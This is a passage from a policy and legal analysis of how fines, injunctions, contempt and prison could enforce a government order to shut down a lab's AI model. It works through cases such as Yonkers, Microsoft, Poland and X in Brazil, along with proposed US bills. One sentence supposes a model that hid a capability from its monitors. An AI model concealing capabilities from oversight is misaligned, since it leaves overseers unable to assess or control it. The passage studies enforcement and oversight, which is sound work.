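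On August 30 de Moraes ordered a nationwide block on X, and his fellow justices upheld the order (ABC News' *Elon Musk's X is back in Brazil after its suspension*). He also froze bank accounts belonging to X and to Starlink, Musk's satellite internet business. On September 11 he ordered R$18.35 million in fines transferred from those accounts to the treasury (JURIST's *Brazil justice unblocks X and Starlink bank accounts*, 2024).

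Later that month X told the court that it had blocked nine accounts and appointed a representative. De Moraes kept X blocked in Brazil until the company had paid its fines (JURIST's *X must pay fines to resume activities in Brazil* (2024)). He lifted the block on October 8, after 39 days and R$28.6 million in fines, according to PPC Land.

X's fines in Brazil came to about $5.2 million, or 24 cents for each of the 22 million users that Fortune (2024) says it had there before the block. Losing those users was almost certainly a stronger reason to comply than the fines were. Many had moved to Threads and Bluesky, although neither rival came close to X's audience. Unlike a fine, the block also ended whatever X earned in Brazil by defying the court.

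### The mine workers' union and the limits on contempt fines

In 1989 the United Mine Workers, an American coal miners' union, ran up more than $64 million in fines, but the courts threw out most of them. A Virginia judge had ordered the striking union not to block mine entrances, throw objects at employees or scatter spikes on roads. When the union disobeyed, he said he would fine it $100,000 for each future violent breach and $20,000 for each nonviolent one. Over the next seven months he found more than 400 breaches.

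The union and the mining companies then settled the strike and agreed to cancel the fines. The judge canceled the $12 million due to the companies but refused to cancel the $52 million due to the state and two counties. In *Mine Workers v. Bagwell* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the union could not be fined the $52 million without a criminal jury trial.

The decision depends on the difference between civil and criminal contempt. Civil contempt fines either compensate the other side or pressure someone to obey. A fine for each day a person fails to carry out an order is usually civil, because obeying stops it from growing. A judge can impose it after notice and a hearing, without a jury. A fixed fine for something already done is usually criminal, because the person can no longer avoid it by obeying.

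The Virginia judge had announced his fines in advance, and the state argued that the union could have avoided them by obeying the court's order. The Supreme Court replied that the same is true of the penalties in any criminal law. The union proposed treating fines for doing something forbidden as criminal and fines for failing to do something required as civil. The Court rejected that too, because a judge can word the same command either way, as "do not strike" or "continue working".

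It looked instead at the order as a whole and concluded that a jury was needed, because the judge had written a detailed code of conduct, policed it across much of the state for months, and imposed very large fines for breaches outside his courtroom.

By this reasoning, a daily fine for refusing a court's order to switch off one model would probably be civil, because the order requires a single act and obeying it stops the fine. An order that let the lab run the model only for some customers, with a list of required safeguards, would be more like the Virginia code of conduct, and a judge might need a jury to fine the lab for each forbidden use. *Bagwell* concerns fines for disobeying a court, so it would not directly govern the fines in the House bills, which begin with an agency's order.

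### What separates quick compliance from long defiance

| Target and order | Fine | Share of revenue or budget | How long fines ran | Total charged | What preceded the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft: give rivals usable documentation | About €1.5–1.8 million a day | 1.6% at first | 675 days | €1.14 billion | Defeat in court |
| Apple: allow other payment systems | €5 million a week, up to €50 million | Under 0.1% | 10 weeks | €50 million | Fine reached its cap |
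| Poland: stop mining at Turów | €500,000 a day | Under 0.2% | 137 days | €68.5 million | Settlement with the Czech Republic |
| Poland: suspend court changes | €1 million a day, later halved | About 0.3% at first | About 19 months | €320.2 million for the last 11 months | Final judgment |
| Yonkers: pass a housing ordinance | $100, doubling daily to $1 million | Up to 108% | About two weeks, with a break | About $1.6 million by day 14 | Service cuts and layoffs |
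| Yahoo: hand over user data | $250,000 a day, doubling weekly (proposed) | 1.3% at first | Never began | Nothing | Refusal to suspend the order |
| X: block accounts, name a representative | Fines taken partly from frozen accounts | 24 cents per Brazilian user in total | 39-day block | R$28.6 million | National block |
| Mine workers: stop unlawful picketing | $20,000 or $100,000 per breach | No daily rate | About seven months | $64 million, almost all canceled | Settlement of the strike |

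The fine's share of revenue does not explain these outcomes well. Yahoo gave in to a threatened fine that started at 1.3 percent of its revenue, while Microsoft held out against one of 1.6 percent. The maximum fines in the House bills, at about 5 and 11 percent of revenue for the lab in the worked example, are well above anything Microsoft, Apple or Poland paid. But Microsoft was ordered to share documentation and could keep selling Windows, whereas a lab under a broad order would have to stop selling its main product. The lab's gain from defiance would also be a much larger share of its revenue.

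Escalating fines have the better record, though only two cases support this. Their main advantage is that a judge doesn't need to know what the target gains from disobeying. A fine that keeps doubling will soon exceed any plausible gain, and the target can see this on the first day. The prospect of larger fines may be why Yonkers gave in after paying about $1.6 million, less than two days of its budget.

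But the starting rate matters if an order is urgent. Yahoo's schedule would not exceed the middle-case gain of $28 million a day for the lab in the worked example until week 8, after a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act had lapsed. The original Yonkers schedule would exceed it on day 20. Courts might not let a fine grow that large, since the appeals court capped the Yonkers fine at $1 million a day.

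A cap on total fines has the opposite effect, because the target knows the most that defiance can cost. Apple could see from the start that ten weeks of delay would cost €50 million. The FRONTIER Act's 45-day limit on provisional orders works much like a cap unless Commerce issues a final order.

Collecting fines promptly did not by itself produce quick compliance. In the dispute over Poland's courts, the European Commission periodically deducted the unpaid fines from the country's EU funds, according to Lawyers Week, yet the fine ran for about 19 months. In Brazil the judge also took money directly, but he had blocked the service as well. The U.S. government could try to withhold payments it owed a defiant lab for services. For the lab in the worked example, that might be $3.7 million a day, less than a fifth of the Kill Switch Act's maximum fine.

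X and Yonkers, the two targets that resisted and then gave in within six weeks, also faced other sanctions, so the effect of the fines is hard to isolate. X faced a block, and a state board had taken control of Yonkers's spending. Yahoo is the case least complicated by other sanctions, but the court never imposed the proposed fine.

The companies that held out longest did not openly reject their orders. Microsoft supplied documentation and argued about its quality and price, while Apple announced changes that were inadequate. A lab would have similar room to argue if an order restricted only some uses of a model, or required safeguards whose adequacy was open to dispute. It would have less to argue about if the order were to shut the whole model down. But a clear order is not enough to ensure compliance, since Poland understood exactly what it had been told to stop at the Turów mine and kept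 mining.

It also matters whether the people who defy an order pay the fine themselves. Polish ministers were spending public money, and a councilman in Yonkers could vote no while the city paid. Judge Sand responded by fining the council members personally, but the Supreme Court objected that personal fines push elected officials to vote for their own interests instead of the public's. Lab executives don't represent voters, so that objection would apply much less to them.

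### Orders that leave little record

These cases cannot show how often daily fines work, because an organization that obeys at once seldom leaves a court judgment or a news story. For example, in January 1988, six months before the standoff, Sand threatened Yonkers with the same schedule of fines over a different housing plan, and the council agreed to the plan later that day. The Supreme Court mentioned the episode only because the city defied the next order.

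The government's motion against Yahoo was due to stay classified until 2033, and officials released it early only after Edward Snowden's disclosures about surveillance caused a public controversy. Other companies may have received similar threats and complied in secret.

A threat can work even when nobody expects a court to carry it out. The law review article *Endgame of Administrative Law* opens with a report that senior managers at EPA took the threat of contempt "quite seriously and personally", although the threat was "not real". A list of organizations that had paid fines would leave out cases like this.

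The record also omits failures where a company secretly disobeyed an order and was never caught or fined. Regulators may choose daily fines mainly for targets they expect to resist, which would make the fines look less effective than they are.

The missing cases, in which firms quietly obeyed, are probably the better guide to how a lab would respond to a narrow shutdown order that costs it little. They are a much weaker guide to its response to an order that threatens most of its revenue. A lab facing such an order would have at least as strong a reason to resist as Microsoft or Apple did, and both kept paying flat fines for weeks or months before they complied.

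## Choosing the amount and form of the daily penalty

Rearranged, the deterrence test gives the fine needed to stop a lab that cares only about money:

F > G / (p × d)

where F is the daily fine, G is the lab's daily gain, and p × d is what each dollar of fine really costs it.

Suppose a lab has a 50 percent chance of having to pay the fine, would pay it three years later, and could earn 10 percent a year on the money until then. Each dollar of fine then costs the lab 0.5/1.1³, or about 38 cents, in today's money. The lab in the worked example gains about $6 million, $28 million or $184 million a day by disobeying, depending on how much of its business the order covers. To outweigh those gains, the fine would have to exceed about $16 million, $75 million or $490 million a day.

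### How the required fine varies

Past enforcement is less encouraging. It suggested a 44 percent chance that fines for open defiance would be paid, after a four-year delay during which the lab earns 12 percent a year. The table repeats the calculation for this middle estimate and for both ends of the range.

| Chance of payment and delay | Cost to the lab of $1 in fines | Narrow order (gain of $6 million) | Middle case ($28 million) | All models ($184 million) |
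|---|---|---|---|---|
| 73%, 2 years | 58 cents | $10 million | $48 million | $317 million |
| 50%, 3 years, 10% return | 38 cents | $16 million | $75 million | $490 million |
| 44%, 4 years | 28 cents | $22 million | $100 million | $660 million |
| 35%, 4 years (fewer government lawsuits) | 22 cents | $27 million | $126 million | $825 million |
| 24%, 6 years | 12 cents | $49 million | $231 million | $1.5 billion |

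The FRONTIER Act's $10 million a day is barely enough to enforce a narrow order under the best assumptions, and too little in every other case. The Kill Switch Act's $20 million a day is enough for a narrow order in the first two rows and just short of enough in the third.

These are the fines that officials would actually have to impose. If they imposed a tenth of the maximum, as one judge did in a Clean Air Act case, the statute would have to allow $1 billion a day to produce a daily fine of $100 million.

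The fine needed depends as much on the estimated gain from defiance as on the odds of payment. If defiance drove away as many customers as the worked example assumed, the gain in the middle case would fall to $19 million a day and a fine of $68 million a day would be enough. But if each day offline cost the lab 1 percent of the affected business for a year, the gain would rise to $128 million a day and the fine would have to be about $460 million. Losing the model for internal research might cost the lab only $7 million a day, but deterring secret use would take a fine of about $61 million a day because the government would probably never prove the violation.

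$100 million a day is a reasonable central figure for an order covering half of this lab's revenue, but it could easily be wrong by a factor of two, and possibly by more than four. The penalty should therefore take a form that still works when the estimate is poor.

### A fixed maximum

Both House bills set a fixed sum. Its main advantage is simplicity, since the lab can read the figure in the statute and nobody has to audit its accounts. But the figure goes out of date quickly. In the third quarter of 2025, when Anthropic was much smaller, a fine of about $8 million a day would have been enough in the middle case, so the FRONTIER Act's $10 million would have sufficed. A year later, under the same assumptions, the fine needed to be $100 million a day.

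Congress could let an agency raise the maximum daily fine as the industry grows. The FRONTIER Act, as Obernolte introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives, would let Commerce raise by regulation the computing power, revenue and spending thresholds that determine which developers the Act covers. Commerce would have to review those thresholds at least every two years. The Kill Switch Act, also in the House, would require Homeland Security to update its definitions of covered companies and systems every year. Neither bill gives the agency similar power over the fine.

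Alternatively, Congress could set a maximum high enough to last. A maximum of $1 billion a day would cover the high case for now, but it would be about 730 times the daily revenue of a company that only just met the Kill Switch Act's revenue threshold. A maximum that is too high for small companies is less of a problem than one that is too low for large companies, because officials can charge less than the maximum but not more.

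### A share of turnover

A fine set as a percentage of sales grows with the company. The European Union's Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest online platforms, lets the European Commission fine a company up to 5 percent of its average daily worldwide sales for each day it defies certain decisions, including urgent interim measures. The Digital Services Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 4 (Art. 49 — 88)*, has a similar 5 percent cap for very large platforms and search engines.

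For the lab in the worked example, 5 percent of daily turnover is $9.2 million, slightly less than the FRONTIER Act's maximum. At the middle estimate of p and d, the fine would have to be 12 percent of turnover for the narrow order, 54 percent for the middle case and 359 percent for an order covering every model. A 5 percent cap may be ample for a platform told to change one of its terms, but a lab told to stop selling its main product has much more to lose.

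The European formula is weaker still for a fast-growing company because it uses revenue from the preceding financial year. If the lab's 2025 revenue averaged $15 million a day, as Anthropic's did in the third quarter of that year, the cap throughout 2026 would be about $750,000 a day. Using revenue from the latest quarter would fix this. Listed companies already publish quarterly revenue, and the law could require other labs to report theirs to the regulator.

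A fine based on a percentage of turnover also affects companies differently depending on what else they sell. Google earns most of its money from advertising, so the same percentage of worldwide turnover would be much larger relative to an AI model's revenue for Google than for Anthropic. A percentage high enough for Anthropic might be higher than necessary for Google, though again officials could charge less than the maximum.

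Under both EU laws, the Commission may reduce the accumulated penalty once a company has obeyed. This helps end a standoff but weakens the penalty for a company that expects the reduction. The Commission can also announce the penalty before it starts. PYMNTS reports that the Commission, in a decision against Apple under the Digital Markets Act, threatened periodic payments if the company failed to end the infringement.

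### What the EU's AI law provides

The EU AI Act has a daily penalty for some AI products but not for the underlying models. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine for a model's provider at €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover in the preceding year, whichever is higher. The article mentions a "periodic penalty payment" among the factors for setting the amount, but it doesn't give the Commission the power to impose one.

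For the lab in the worked example, 3 percent of a year's turnover is about $2 billion at current sales. On the middle estimate, that would cost the lab about $560 million, or 20 days of its middle-case gain. After that, the lab could keep defying the order without a further fine unless the Commission could bring a second case. If the fine were based on 2025 sales at the same rate, it would be about $164 million, less than one day's revenue in late 2026.

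The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that the EU published on July 24, 2026, introduced the daily penalty and took effect three days later (Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026)). Under the EU AI Act's *Article 75c*, the AI Office can charge a company up to 5 percent of daily turnover to make it carry out corrective measures, submit to an inspection or obey a decision that it has broken the law. The article is clumsily worded and, read literally, might allow 5 percent of a year's turnover for each day, or about $3.4 billion for the lab in the worked example. But the Digital Markets Act clearly means daily turnover, and a court would probably read the AI Act the same way.

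The daily penalty applies only to systems that the AI Office supervises. According to the European Commission's *Article 75*, these include AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, with some exceptions, and systems built into very large platforms and search engines. A lab could therefore face a daily penalty over its own chatbot. If the lab only supplied the model to another business that built its own product on it, the lab would face the single fine instead.

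The closest European equivalent to a shutdown order is in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). If there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests, the European Commission can keep a general-purpose model off the EU market on preliminary evidence of a breach, even before it opens formal proceedings. But Article 101 of the AI Act doesn't list defiance of such an interim measure as a separate ground for a fine. The Commission would presumably have to fine the underlying breach, or show that the provider had ignored a measure requested under another part of the Act. Before imposing a fine, it would have to give the provider at least 21 days to respond to its preliminary findings.

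The European approach would help in a case like this because the Commission calculates the fine on worldwide turnover but can restrict sales only within the EU. If a fifth of the lab's sales were in Europe, the middle-case gain from defying the Commission would be about $5.5 million a day. A daily fine of $9.2 million would outweigh that gain if the lab expected to pay promptly, but not at the middle estimates of p and d.

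### A multiple of the gain

A fine tied to the lab's gain follows the deterrence test most closely. American criminal law already allows a version of this. Under 18 U.S.C. 3571(d), a court can fine a convicted offender up to twice the gross gain from the crime, or twice the victims' gross loss, unless calculating the figure would unduly complicate or prolong sentencing.

A fine of twice the gain deters only if each dollar of the fine costs the lab more than 50 cents. At the middle estimate, each dollar costs it 28 cents, so the fine would have to be 3.6 times the gain. This multiple ranges from 1.7 on the best assumptions to 8.2 on the worst. A court could reduce the multiple by adding interest at the lab's own cost of capital until the fine is paid, as the EPA does with polluters. The lab would then gain nothing from delay, and the multiple would only have to exceed 1/p, or 2.3 at the middle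 estimate. A fine of three times the gain plus that interest would leave a margin of about 30 percent.

This form adjusts to the scope of the order without a new decision by Congress. A lab that switched off 80 percent of its servers and kept a fifth of its sales would owe a fifth as much as one that ignored the order. Under a flat daily fine, both might owe the same, so a lab that had already missed the deadline would have little reason to comply in part.

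The weakness of this approach is that the lab's gain is hard to estimate. Three times the middle-case gain could be anywhere from $42 million to $123 million a day, because nobody can be sure how much spending customers would have moved to older models. An official estimate would also probably be too low. If a court recognized only half of the real gain, a fine of three times the recognized gain would be only 1.5 times the real gain, and the lab would expect to come out ahead.

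The lab knows its own gain from defying a shutdown order better than any regulator does, which partly helps the government. If the lab expects a court to estimate that gain roughly correctly, it can tell on the first day that defiance won't be profitable, even if the regulator can't yet estimate the gain.

### A fine that doubles

A doubling fine needs the least information. If it starts at $10 million and doubles each day, the total after n days is

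$10 million × (2ⁿ − 1)

By day 8 the total is $2.55 billion, more than the $1.47 billion that the lab in the worked example has taken in over those eight days. By day 14 it is $164 billion, more than the $146.6 billion of cash and credit that Anthropic could draw on in September 2026.

The lab has reason to comply earlier, once the next day's fine, adjusted for the chance and delay of payment, exceeds the next day's gain. In the middle case this happens on day 5, when the fine reaches $160 million. A lab that understood the schedule would defy the order for four days and then comply, having gained about $70 million. If the order covered all of its models, the lab would defy it for seven days and gain about $930 million.

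If the fine doubles each day, errors in the regulator's estimates have little effect. A lab whose actual chance of having to pay is half what the regulator assumed, or whose gain is twice as large, holds out for one more day. Under a flat fine, the same error could mean that the lab never complies.

But a delay of four to seven days may be too long in an emergency, so the opening rate should be higher. Starting at $100 million would be barely enough to make the middle-case lab obey at once, and would cut the high-case delay to three days. The fine also needs a cap. Without one, it would pass $1.5 trillion, Anthropic's valuation when it sold shares in November, on day 18 and leave the lab judgment-proof.

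| Form, applied to the worked lab | Fine on day 1 | Fine on day 8 | Enough for the middle case? | Enough for all models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kill Switch Act's flat maximum | $20 million | $20 million | No | No |
| 5 percent of current daily turnover | $9.2 million | $9.2 million | No | No |
| Three times the gain, plus a return until payment | $84 million or $552 million | Same | Yes, if the court finds the full gain | Yes, if the court finds the full gain |
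| $10 million, doubling daily | $10 million | $1.28 billion | From day 5 | From day 8 |

Congress could combine the better features by starting the fine at 60 percent of the lab's average daily revenue in the latest quarter and doubling it each day until it reached four times that revenue. The lab in the worked example would owe $110 million for the first day, $221 million for the second, $442 million for the third and $736 million for each day after that. In the middle case, the lab should obey immediately. If the order covered every model, the lab would still gain about $340 million from three days of defiance, but a fourth day would lose it money. Nobody would have to calculate the lab's gain from defiance, and the fine would rise as the lab's revenue grew.

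### Constitutional limits on the amount

The Eighth Amendment to the U.S. Constitution forbids "excessive fines". In *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), the Supreme Court held that a punitive forfeiture is excessive if it is grossly disproportional to the gravity of the offense. Hosep Bajakajian had tried to leave the country with $357,144 in cash without reporting it, and the government wanted to keep all of it. The Court did not allow this because the money was lawful and the failure to report it had done little harm.

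A lab that defied an order under the FRONTIER Act would have a weaker case against a large fine, because the order would rest on a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A fine of $736 million a day is large, but less than the damage the order is meant to prevent. An uncapped doubling fine would reach $82 billion for the fourteenth day alone, which would be very hard to defend. Large fines would be harder to justify under the Kill Switch Act, because its orders can follow an incident that harmed nobody.

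It is unclear whether the Excessive Fines Clause protects companies, a question the Supreme Court left open in 1989. Colorado's highest court held that it does in *Dami Hospitality* (2019), a case about a motel operator that had gone without workers' compensation insurance for years. The court also held that judges should compare each day's fine with the harm from that day's violation, instead of looking only at the total. This approach would favor a high daily fine for a short period, provided that each additional day of running the model was itself dangerous.

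A penalty can also be unconstitutional if it is so severe that people are afraid to challenge the law in court. In *Ex parte Young* (1908), the Supreme Court struck down Minnesota's penalties for violating its cuts to railroad rates. The penalties were so severe that no company would dare break the law to test it, which had the same effect as barring the railroads from court. Seven years later, in *Wadley Southern Railway v. Georgia*, the Court upheld a penalty against a railroad that had ignored an order it could have asked a court to review. A very large fine is therefore easier to defend if the lab can challenge the shutdown order without risking the fine.

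General Electric tried to use *Young* against EPA's power to order companies to clean up hazardous waste. Seyfarth's *U.S. EPA's Use of CERCLA Section 106 Administrative Orders Upheld* explains that a company that receives such an order must either pay for the cleanup or risk daily penalties and up to triple damages. In 2010, after a decade of litigation, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled for EPA. According to FindLaw's *General Elec. Co. v. Jackson* (2010), the court reasoned that a company can refuse to comply and make EPA sue, which gives it a hearing before it loses any property. The law also excuses a company that had "sufficient cause" to refuse, so a company with a good objection can raise it without being ruined by the penalties.

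Business groups thought this gave companies too little protection. In a brief, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce called the system "extraordinarily coercive". A brief published by Hollingsworth LLP (2020) argued that due process requires at least prompt court review, and that the chance to defy an order is not enough because defiance itself deprives a company of property.

Two years after the General Electric ruling, the Supreme Court gave such companies part of what they wanted when it ruled unanimously that Michael and Chantell Sackett could challenge an EPA order in court before EPA sued them. EPA had ordered the Sacketts to undo work on land that it considered a protected wetland, denied them a hearing and argued that they could not sue first. According to National Law Review's *Supreme Court to U.S. EPA*, the Court noted that each day they waited for EPA to sue added $75,000 to what they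 might owe. The Congressional Research Service explains that people who receive these wetlands orders no longer have to wait, while penalties accrue, before a court hears their objection. However, the fines can keep growing during the lawsuit unless the court pauses the order.

The Sacketts' victory would not help a lab much against a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act. *Sackett v EPA* (Scalia 2012) explains that courts presume people can challenge agency action, but the rest of a statute can overcome that presumption. The FRONTIER Act does so explicitly by declaring that a provisional order is not final agency action. The bill also lacks the protections General Electric had, because its emergency section has no "sufficient cause" defense and a lab can't contest a final order when the government sues to collect the fine.

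A lab ordered to stop for up to 45 days would therefore have a serious argument under *Young*, and the argument would get stronger as the fine grew. The lab could make it immediately, because the bill lets courts hear claims that the emergency section itself is unconstitutional. A judge might not be troubled by a fine of $10 million a day, given how much money the lab has, but at $736 million a day the lack of early review could lead a court to throw out the whole penalty. The Kill Switch Act is safer in this respect, because a lab can go to a federal appeals court after the order and nothing in the Act stops that court from pausing the order.

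*Jarkesy* has a similar effect because it requires a jury trial before a company has to pay. The trial delays collection, but it also guarantees the kind of hearing that led the court to uphold EPA's system in the General Electric case. Congress could more easily defend a very large fine that a lab pays only after a trial than a smaller one that an agency collects by itself.

### The case against very large fines

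The main objection is that the government will sometimes be wrong. A lab that can't afford to disobey will switch off a harmless model, and its customers will suffer too. If an order wrongly shut down every model for 45 days, the lab in the worked example would lose $8.3 billion in revenue. A large fine could also make labs too cautious when an order is unclear. If a lab faced a fine of $736 million a day for guessing wrong about which later models a FRONTIER Act order covers, it might shut down every model trained on any of the suspended model's outputs. Congress could reduce this problem by letting a lab ask whether a model is covered, and not fining the lab until it gets an answer.

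Faster review would limit the damage from a mistaken order without weakening the fine. The FRONTIER Act requires the trial court to set a schedule within 10 days of a lawsuit and to move as fast as possible, but it sets no deadline for a ruling. If a judge had to rule within 14 days of the order, the most the lab could lose to a mistaken shutdown of all its models would fall from $8.3 billion to $2.6 billion. Two weeks is little time to judge a model's abilities, so the judge might first decide only whether the evidence justified keeping the model off for longer.

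Refunding the fines if a court later finds the order unlawful seems fair, and would help the penalty survive a challenge under *Young*. But it would also encourage a lab to defy the order in the hope that a court overturns it. If the lab thought it had an even chance of winning, on top of the risks already counted in p, the expected penalty would halve, and the fine needed in the middle case would double to about $200 million a day.

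Compensating labs that obey would work better. If the government promised to repay the lost profit whenever a court overturned an order, the same lab would expect to recover, on average, half of what it lost by obeying. Its gain from defiance would fall from $28 million to about $14 million a day, and a daily fine of about $50 million would be enough. Taxpayers would pay about $1.24 billion if a court overturned a 45-day order in the middle case. That would give officials a reason to check their evidence, but it might also make them hesitate to issue a correct order.

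Escrow would keep the lab from saving money by delaying payment. The lab would pay each day's fine into an account held by the court, which would refund it with a full market return if the lab won. The fine needed in the middle case would then fall from $100 million to $64 million a day. But the lab would have to hand over money before trial. In *Connecticut v. Doehr* (1991), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let people tie up a defendant's property before trial without a hearing, even when there was no emergency. A judge should therefore hold a short hearing before ordering the escrow. Even then, the lab might object that it was paying a punishment before a jury had found it liable.

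Large fines also make it more dangerous to give officials this power. An administration could threaten a lab it disliked with a shutdown order, knowing the lab couldn't afford to resist. The FRONTIER Act offers some protection. Commerce must describe the danger, state what would end the order, and notify Congress within three days. If the lab asks for a hearing, Commerce must show adequate evidence. It has 14 days to answer a request to lift the order. These rules would expose a baseless order, but they wouldn't stop it from lasting several weeks. Early review by a judge could prevent that.

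Finally, officials may not use a penalty they think is extreme. The European Commission charged Microsoft less than it was entitled to, and an American court counted fewer days of violation because the daily penalty was mandatory. If raising the daily fine F lowers p, the chance that it is paid, some of the increase is wasted. But raising the fine from $20 million to $100 million a day would lower the expected fine only if p dropped by more than 80 percent, from 44 percent to less than 9 percent. That might happen if the law made $100 million mandatory for every violation, including accidental ones. It is much less likely if officials can start lower for a lab that is trying to comply and keep the full rate for open defiance.

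## Injunctions, criminal charges and cut-offs of computing power as backing for the fine

A daily fine lets a lab choose between paying and obeying. Other sanctions can remove that choice, either because the lab can't pay to avoid them or because someone other than the lab stops the model. The FRONTIER Act provides for several, including court orders, prison sentences and duties on companies that help the lab. The Kill Switch Act relies mainly on a lawsuit.

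### Getting a court to repeat the order

Disobeying an agency's shutdown order is not contempt of court, so the government must first get a judge to order the shutdown. Under the FRONTIER Act, as Obernolte introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives, the Attorney General can ask the federal trial court in Washington to enforce a shutdown order once a lab has violated it or "is about to". If a lab announced that it would ignore the order, the government could sue the same day.

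Someone who wants an injunction normally has to show that the violation is causing irreparable harm, meaning harm that money can't undo. The judge also weighs the hardship to each side and the public interest. The FRONTIER Act drops the irreparable-harm requirement and says the court "shall issue" an order requiring compliance once the government shows a violation. The lab therefore couldn't prolong the case by arguing about how dangerous its model is.

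In *Hecht Co. v. Bowles* (1944), the Supreme Court held that a trial judge could refuse an injunction despite similar wording in a wartime price-control law, which said that an injunction "or other order shall be granted" against violators. The violator, a Washington department store, had overcharged customers by mistake and had already corrected its prices. The Court relied partly on the words "other order", which left room for something milder. The FRONTIER Act's phrase is "other order requiring compliance", which removes most of that room.

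A provisional order is harder to enforce this way, because a judge would have to compel obedience to an order that the bill forbids courts to review. In *Yakus v. United States* (1944), the Supreme Court let courts convict sellers of breaking price rules without hearing arguments that the rules were invalid. Those sellers, however, could have taken their objections to a special court. A lab, by contrast, would have only Commerce's own hearing for up to 45 days. A judge might well refuse to act until Commerce issued a final order.

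Under the Kill Switch Act, as Lieu introduced it in the U.S. House, the Attorney General could sue only for "appropriate relief", so a judge would probably apply the usual test for an injunction, which includes irreparable harm. In *Starbucks v. McKinney* (2024), the Supreme Court held that judges must use that test under a labor law that lets them grant "just and proper" relief, because Congress had not clearly said otherwise. The Attorney General could easily show irreparable harm if a model had already killed 10 people, but would find it much harder if the model had hidden a capability from its monitors and hurt nobody.

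Under Anthropic's draft bill, the government would have to go to court before it could block a model. According to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026), the court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or outside evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, objects that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model running. A lab would face contempt as soon as it disobeyed the order, but the government would have a harder time getting the order.

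States can also ask for injunctions. On September 28, 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sought one against OpenAI. It would stop the company from building new models without independent guardrails and keep minors off ChatGPT (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). He argues that OpenAI can't properly regulate its own technology, according to a summary by Walker and Lotz (2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*). Such an order would be difficult to enforce through contempt unless it specified what counts as an adequate guardrail.

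The FRONTIER Act would leave some room for such suits, because its exclusivity clause binds only federal officials and it preserves state laws that apply to businesses generally. Anthropic's draft, by contrast, would stop state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, according to Hashim. Lieu might object to that, since Broadband Breakfast reports that he would reject any bill that prevents states from going further than federal standards.

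### How long it would take

A coal strike in 1946 shows how quickly a court can move. The US government was then running the mines, and on November 18 it obtained a restraining order against a strike by the United Mine Workers. The miners walked out anyway. On December 3 the judge found the union and its president, John L. Lewis, in contempt, and the next day he fined the union $3.5 million and Lewis $10,000. Lewis called off the strike on December 7, nineteen days after the restraining order. In *United States v. United Mine Workers* (1947), the Supreme Court reduced the union's fine but held that people must obey a court order until a court overturns it, even if the order is unlawful.

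The table gives rough estimates for a lab that openly defied an order, counted from the first day of defiance.

| Step | FRONTIER Act, final order | Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Attorney General sues | Day 1, or before the deadline | Days 2–7, after a referral |
| Judge orders the lab to obey | Days 2–5 | Days 7–21 |
| Judge finds the lab in contempt | Days 7–14 | Days 14–35 |

An appeal would add time if a higher court suspended the injunction. Stopping hidden internal use would take far longer, because the government couldn't sue until it had found evidence.

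Even on the faster schedule, the lab has time to profit. In the middle case, the lab in the worked example would gain $392 million from 14 days of defiance. If it were fined the FRONTIER Act's maximum for those days, and each dollar of fine cost it 28 cents after allowing for delay and the chance that it never pays, the expected penalty would be $39 million. It could plan to obey as soon as the judge found it in contempt and still come out about $350 million ahead. An injunction can end the defiance, but the lab has no financial reason to obey sooner unless it expects a large fine for the first two weeks.

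### What a judge can do to a defiant lab

The maximum fines in the House bills don't limit contempt fines. A judge could set a coercive fine high enough to outweigh the lab's gain and increase it if the lab still refused. The lab would also have to pay much sooner, since a judge can usually impose such a fine without a jury. If prompt collection raised the lab's cost per dollar of fine from 28 cents to 90 cents, the fine needed in the middle case would fall from $100 million a day to about $31 million.

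The judge could also jail the executives responsible until the lab obeyed, or have someone else carry out the shutdown. Under Rule 70 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, if a party fails to do what a judgment requires, the court can appoint another person to do it at that party's expense. A judge could send an engineer, with US marshals, to switch off the servers. The engineer would need to understand the lab's systems, so the Kill Switch Act's requirement that labs maintain a working shutdown capability would also help.

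Contempt makes enforcement somewhat less dependent on the Justice Department. If government lawyers decline to prosecute a criminal contempt, the judge can appoint a private lawyer to do it. But only the Attorney General can sue to enforce a shutdown order, and coercive fines would probably end if the government dropped its case. A president can also pardon criminal contempt, as Donald Trump did in 2017 for Joe Arpaio, a former Arizona sheriff who had defied a judge's order about immigration patrols.

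### Prison for the people who decide

Anyone who willfully violates an order under the FRONTIER Act, or who "directs, induces, or procures" a violation, could face up to 10 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million per violation. Willfulness should be easy to prove if a lab's leaders have received the order and announced that they won't obey it, but much harder if they claim to believe that an unclear order didn't cover a newer model. The Kill Switch Act has no criminal penalty.

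A threat of prison works differently from a corporate fine because an executive can't pass the penalty on to shareholders. If a lab worth $1.5 trillion paid the maximum of $450 million for 45 days of defiance, it would lose 0.03 percent of its value. An executive with $5 billion of its shares would lose about $1.5 million, and would probably gain more than that if defiance protected the lab's sales. Almost anyone in that position would consider a year in prison far worse than losing $1.5 million.

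The threat of criminal charges may work best on people with less to gain. Engineers keep the model running, but most would benefit little from another month of sales, and each would risk the same maximum sentence as the chief executive. They might also face the civil fine, because the bill binds "any other person" who knows of the order and acts in concert with the developer. That could include the lab's staff, so in theory an individual could owe up to $10 million a day. If enough engineers refused to take part, the leaders couldn't defy the order.

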